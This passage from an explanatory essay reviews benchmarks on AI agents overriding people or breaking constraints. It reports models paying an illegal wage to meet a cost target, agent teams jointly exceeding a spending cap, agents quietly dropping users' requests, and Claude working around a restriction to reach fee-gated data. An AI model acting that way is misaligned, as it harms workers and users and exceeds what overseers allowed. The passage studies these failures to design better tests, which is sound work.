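No model did well on both sets. The models that protected people best were also the most likely to give up their target to save a chair, which is the same trade-off between missed and needless overrides. When Simhi and colleagues asked the models which option was more harmful, their answers broadly agreed with people's, so the models that chose the harmful option could mostly identify it as harmful.

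These models date from 2024 and 2025 and have since been replaced by much stronger ones, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. The control set is still useful, because without it a model that always picked the cautious option would look perfect. The forced choice makes the test less realistic, since a real dispatcher could ask someone or look for another plan. The harms in the test are economic, physical, emotional or legal, so it doesn't directly measure whether a model would override a person's choice.

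More recent tests come closer to measuring override behavior. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) found that AI agents planning trips met fewer constraints when the task grew longer or their tools became unreliable. Compliance with users' explicit requests fell more than compliance with commonsense constraints, though the plans could still look workable. A coordinator that failed this way might produce a good schedule but quietly drop a driver's request to avoid a certain road.

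*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) required language models to meet a labor-cost target that became stricter over time. Once the target fell to 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum wage of 2,320, five models paid the illegal wage and three did not. When the target could still be met legally, all of them obeyed the law. This is good evidence that the target caused the violations. It also suggests checking, as a safeguard, that a coordinator can meet its target without breaking any rule.

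Several agents can also break a limit together. *EAIR* (2026) gave teams of agents a total of $40 to spend on payments to a customer over a simulated quarter, and let agents approve payments of up to $20 on their own. Teams exceeded the $40 cap in 48 of 60 runs. In 47 of these, several agents had made payments that were each within the $20 limit. This happened in 21 of 30 runs under mild pressure to meet performance targets and in 26 of 30 under strong pressure, a difference small enough to be chance. The extra spending didn't improve service. Similarly, a coordinator that lets each of its modules delay a driver by five minutes could hold her for half an hour, so the cap on delay has to apply to the total.

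When a model breaks a rule, testers also need to know whether someone effectively ordered it to. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) uses two versions of each scenario. In one, the instructions demand a certain result, and in the other, they only describe an incentive for achieving it. A model that breaks the rules in the first version may be too obedient, while one that breaks them in the second has put the result ahead of the rules without being ordered to.

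Workarounds also occur outside benchmarks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases, with minimal real-world impact, in which its model Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping, for example to access data that required a fee.

A direct test would give a model that coordinates traffic a delay target it can't meet if a fifth of drivers decline their detours. Testers would count how often the model accepts a refusal, asks again, hides the option to decline, or reroutes the driver anyway. The control set would contain refusals that the model should not accept, such as when a driver insists on taking a road that the police have closed. The model should also be able to report that it can't meet the target, because a good human dispatcher would.
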